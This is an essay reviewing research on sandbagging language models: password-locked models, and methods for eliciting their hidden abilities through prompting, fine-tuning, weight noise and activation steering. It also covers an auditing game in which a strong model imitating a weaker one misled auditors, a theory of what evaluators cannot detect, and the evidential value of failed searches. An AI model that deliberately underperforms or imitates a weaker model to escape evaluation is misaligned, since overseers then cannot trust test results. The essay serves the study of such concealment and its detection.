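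Reinforcement learning doesn't need demonstrations. The model attempts problems, a checker marks the attempts, and training makes the successful ones more likely. This restored most of the hidden performance on coding and on explaining faults, but it did much worse on maths, where the weak model that the locked one imitated almost never succeeded. In one method, each round produced 640 attempts and trained the model on the best 64. If only one attempt in 1,000 is right, more than half of the rounds produce no correct answer, and most of the others train the model on one correct answer and 63 wrong ones. When the locked model wrote only random text, there were no successful attempts to reward.

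### Prompts, training and noise compared

*The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter, van der Weij and colleagues, 2025) added a harder lock called circuit-breaking, which disrupts a model's internal activity unless the prompt contains the password. According to Mahran's summary, prompting recovered the ability to answer multiple-choice questions under both kinds of lock, but only fine-tuning recovered the circuit-broken model's ability to write code.

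Another method is to add random noise to a model's weights. This normally makes the model worse, but if a small mechanism is holding the model back, noise might break that mechanism before it damages much else. Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024) found in *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* that noise raised the scores of models told to underperform in all 17 combinations of model and test. The best noisy versions of two password-locked models also scored 5 and 3.1 times as high as the originals.

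Those ratios make the method look stronger than it is. A model whose score rises fivefold must have started at 20% or less, and the ratio doesn't show how much of the hidden ability came back. Each ratio also uses the best score from about 100 noise levels. That selection can't explain the whole effect, because models that weren't underperforming improved by at most 14% under the same procedure.

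Later studies found that noise did much less. Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, locked eleven models on school science questions and measured

share recovered = (accuracy after elicitation − locked accuracy) / (accuracy with the password − locked accuracy).

Fine-tuning recovered 90% to 103% on average, depending on the model, while noise recovered 0% to 3%. But when the team added circuit-breaking to a lock, fine-tuning recovered no more than 19%.

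Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks*, got a different ranking with the models from *The Elicitation Game*. These are the accuracies for two versions of Mistral, a base model and a chat model:

| Method | Locked base | Locked chat | Circuit-broken base | Circuit-broken chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
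| Writing the start of the model's reply | 57% | 50% | 61% | 25% |
| Five worked examples in the prompt | 58% | 51% | 27% | 28% |
| Noise in the weights | 16% | 16% | 0% | 0% |
| Fine-tuning with LoRA | 39% | 21% | 55% | 34% |
| Fine-tuning all the weights | 28% | 18% | 58% | 29% |

On the plain locks, both kinds of prompting beat both kinds of fine-tuning. This may be partly because the demonstrations came from MMLU, the general-knowledge test, while the locks covered questions about hazardous knowledge. Greenblatt's team had found that training outside the locked subject did little. Fine-tuning results also varied a lot from run to run.

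The best method also depended on the model. Niyigaba and colleagues tested models that had simply been told to underperform on MMLU. With worked examples in the prompt, Qwen3-32B scored 73%, compared with 64% after full fine-tuning. For Mistral-24B, the figures were 16% and 68%. A tester who tried only one method could have underestimated either model.

Even the right method can fail if testers don't apply it strongly enough. Le and colleagues found a direction in the model's internal activity that separated its locked state from its unlocked one, then changed the activity along that direction:

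new activity = h − (h · v)v + tv.

Here h is the original activity, v is the direction (with length 1) and t is the typical value along v when the model is unlocked. The formula replaces the activity's value along v with t. This recovered 94% to 101% of the gap on the eleven models. When the team moved one model's activity gradually from the locked value to the unlocked one, accuracy stayed low until about 60% of the way and then jumped, so a tester who stopped halfway would have seen no sign of the ability.

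The method needs examples of the model performing honestly, which the team got by using the password. A version of the method that never used the password closed only about 28% of the gap on a test of hazardous knowledge.

### Looking for a lock without knowing where it is

In most of these studies, the experimenters knew which models they had locked. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team at the AI Security Institute prepared five models, and another team had to work out which were underperforming. The two locked models were Cedar, which imitated a much smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, on most tasks, and Oak, which underperformed only on hacking exercises. Oak's "password" was a description of its tools indented by two spaces instead of four. The first team gave two of the three harmless models odd habits, such as using double negatives, to mislead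 the second team.

When the searchers could not train the models, they classified only one of the five correctly and concluded that only Cedar was fit to deploy. When they could, they classified two correctly. A single correct demonstration restored both locked models' full performance on the task it came from, although the researchers tried this on Oak's hacking exercises only after the game. Training Oak on other tasks did not improve its hacking score, so a tester facing a lock this narrow has to choose the right task to train on.

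Training also raised the scores of harmless models, by 10 percentage points in one case. On Oak's hacking exercises, a demonstration added about 35 points, while the password added only 13. Much of that gain must therefore have come from something other than removing the lock, such as learning from the demonstration. A large improvement after fine-tuning doesn't prove that the model had been underperforming.

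### How planted abilities differ from natural ones

Locks may be easier to undo than natural gaps between what a model can do and what it shows. Most of these locks were added with a small amount of training on a finished model. When Greenblatt's team locked small networks from the start of their training, unlocking them took two to four times as many demonstrations. The larger models had also just been trained to do the hidden task well, so the ability may have been unusually easy to elicit.

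Taylor and colleagues point out that a model that works out for itself how to sandbag might adapt to resist elicitation, but might also be easier to catch if it had to reason about when to underperform. Le and colleagues tested models that had learned through reinforcement learning to underperform whenever a prompt looked like a test. Their method worked on these models when the answer was a single letter, but mostly failed when the models wrote out their answers.

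The experimenters also began every study knowing what ability to look for, with a named task and a set of right answers. The best elicitation method here would not have revealed that a network can tell a person's sex from a retinal image unless someone, or an automated search, had first proposed the question. Locked models therefore test only how well a method elicits an ability that has already been proposed.

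### Inputs an agent cannot tell apart

A failed search may also reflect the limits of whoever judges the answers. Mahran treats the evaluator and the model in the same way, as agents that can tell some inputs apart and not others. If P(s) is what an agent perceives when it receives the input s, the agent can't distinguish s from s′ when

P(s) = P(s′).

Putting all such inputs together divides the possible inputs into groups, which Mahran calls the agent's partition. One partition is at least as fine as another if it separates every pair of inputs that the other separates.

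Take four retinal photographs, of a healthy man, a healthy woman, a man with eye disease and a woman with eye disease. Suppose for simplicity that all a doctor can see in them is whether the eye is healthy. The doctor's partition has two groups. One model has the same two groups, and another can also detect sex, so it has four:

| Photograph | What the doctor sees | Answer of the two-group model | What the four-group model detects | Its answer |
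|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy man | Healthy | "Healthy" | Healthy, male | "Healthy" |
| Healthy woman | Healthy | "Healthy" | Healthy, female | "Healthy" |
| Man with disease | Diseased | "Diseased" | Diseased, male | "Diseased" |
| Woman with disease | Diseased | "Diseased" | Diseased, female | "Diseased" |

The two models give the same answer for every photograph, so neither the doctor nor anyone else who sees only the answers can tell which model detects sex.

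A model with a coarser partition than the doctor's can't hide it in this way. If it can't distinguish the healthy woman from the woman with disease, it has to give both photographs the same answer, so one answer will be wrong. The doctor will notice as long as both photographs are in the test. If the model instead answers "healthy" at random with probability λ, its chance of getting both right is λ(1 − λ), which is at most 1/4. Its chance of getting both right in all of m independent repetitions is at most 1/4^m.

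Mahran's one-sided bound combines these two results. Mahran states it using an "echo test", in which the evaluator sends an input and accepts any reply that looks the same to the evaluator as that input. A model that passes on every input must have a partition at least as fine as the evaluator's, meaning it can distinguish any inputs the evaluator can. Passing puts no upper limit on how much more the model can distinguish.

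The bound depends on several assumptions. The model's reply must depend only on what it perceives in the current input, not on earlier ones. The evaluator must hold any randomness fixed or handle it by repetition, and must test every input, or at least every pair that the model might confuse. Each input must have an acceptable reply. A finer model can pass as a coarser one only if it also knows how the evaluator groups the inputs and can work out the matching answers.

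A failed echo test is also a poor sign of concealment, because a model that perfectly imitates the evaluator's partition never fails, while an honest model with weaker discrimination does. Something similar happened in the auditing game, although the searchers weren't using an echo test and the rules encouraged extreme ratings. One of the harmless models, Yew, was a copy of Llama 3.1 8B padded with layers that did nothing. The searchers initially rated it 95% likely to be sandbagging but gave only 25% to Cedar, a strong model that was imitating Llama 3.1 8B.

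### How much of this applies to real tests

The theory covers what a model can tell apart, not how competent it is, so it has limited use for language models. A language model that can copy its prompt can pass any echo test, so its wrong answers come from a lack of competence. The minimum is more informative for a system that discards detail, such as an image network that shrinks photographs before processing them.

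The theory also assumes that the finer model can compute the coarser model's answers. This is trivial in the example with four photographs, but imitating all the mistakes of a weaker language model is much harder. To make Cedar convincing, Taylor's team trained it to match the probabilities the small model gave to every possible next token. This fooled people who had a combined 160 working hours, but the theorem requires exact imitation, which the training did not achieve.

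Evaluators can also use other information to make distinctions they would otherwise miss. With the patient's file, the doctor can tell all four photographs apart. Mahran calls the combined partition a join. It is finer than either partition alone whenever each separates a pair that the other merges. But a hundred doctors who can all see only disease still couldn't distinguish sex, because their partitions are the same.

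Better labels don't solve the problem of concealment. With the file, the doctor can confirm that a model detects sex if it answers correctly. But a model that can detect sex and keeps answering as though it couldn't still gives the same answers as a model that can't.

The bound applies only to the behaviour of a fixed model, so changing the model is another way round it. Fine-tuning and noise both create a slightly different model, which may no longer conceal anything. The successes with password-locked models therefore don't contradict the theory. Mahran uses the theory to explain those results after the fact, and also derives predictions that nobody has tested yet. One is that noise that breaks a lock should restore the model's original answer to each question, rather than just raise its total score.

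### Concealment and unasked questions

The four-group model's answers would look the same whether it was concealing information about sex or nobody had asked for it, but the two situations call for different remedies.

To conceal an ability, a model has to recognise when to do so and produce a convincing weaker answer. Asking again in the same way won't reveal the ability, but training the model, adding noise or examining its internals might. Probes for deception gave unusually high scores for Cedar, but the searchers didn't trust the scores enough to act on them, partly because odd behaviour in other models had caused false alarms.

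When an ability has gone unnoticed because nobody asked about it, the model isn't withholding it, and a tester may need only a good question and a set of reference labels to find it. None of the networks that identified sex from retinal images, race from X-rays or letters from the sound of typing was hiding its ability. Mahran's conclusion that evaluators can't rule out an ability without the model's cooperation is less discouraging in these cases, because there is no reason to doubt the cooperation.

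A password-locked model is an imperfect guide to abilities that nobody has asked a model to use. Its training suppresses the right answer, which could make elicitation harder than it would be for an ability that was never suppressed. But its training also made the right answer easy to produce, whereas an ability that arises as a by-product of training may need more examples before the model can use it in its replies.

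### What a failed search is worth

How much a failed search should change our minds can be calculated. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, does this for tests that look for harmful outputs, and the same formula works for abilities. Let q₁ be the chance that one attempt gives a positive result if the model has the ability, and q₀ the chance that it does so if the model lacks it. After n independent failures, the odds that the model has the ability should be multiplied by

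((1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀))ⁿ.

If q₁ is 0.9 and q₀ is 0.1, a single failure divides the odds by nine. In one of Kaur's examples, a test finds harmful output in one reply in 1,000 from a risky model and one in 2,000 from an acceptable one. Dividing the odds by nine would then take about 4,400 clean replies. If q₁ and q₀ are equal, no number of failures changes the odds.

Testers can estimate q₁ from locked models and q₀ from harmless ones. Fine-tuning worked on all eleven of Le's plain locks, but with so few trials the true success rate could still plausibly be as low as 76%. If q₁ is 0.76 and q₀ is zero, one failed attempt at fine-tuning lowers the probability that the model has the ability from 50% to about 19%. Noise recovered almost nothing from the same locks, so a failed noise test is very weak evidence that the ability is absent. These figures are optimistic for real models, because Le's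 eleven models came from a few families and had the same kind of lock. The circuit-breaking results show that q₁ can fall sharply when the lock is different.

The formula also assumes that the attempts are independent, which they often aren't. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a model has an ability, and three methods each have a 50% chance of revealing it if it exists and no chance of a false positive. If the methods fail for unrelated reasons, three failures lower the chance that the model has the ability to 11%. If they always fail together because of a shared cause, three failures give no more evidence than one, and the chance falls only to 33%. Kaur makes a similar point about a model that recognises tests and follows one policy throughout them, since more prompts then mostly provide the same information.

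A negative result is most useful when stated narrowly. Suppose a general-purpose model that isn't concealing anything picks the man's eye in 500 of 1,000 pairs of retinal photographs. By the usual 95% margin of error, the result rules out accuracy above about 53% on similar photographs with the same prompt and image size. The model might still do better with sharper images or after a few labelled examples, and the result is no evidence about age, smoking or anything else the photographs might reveal.
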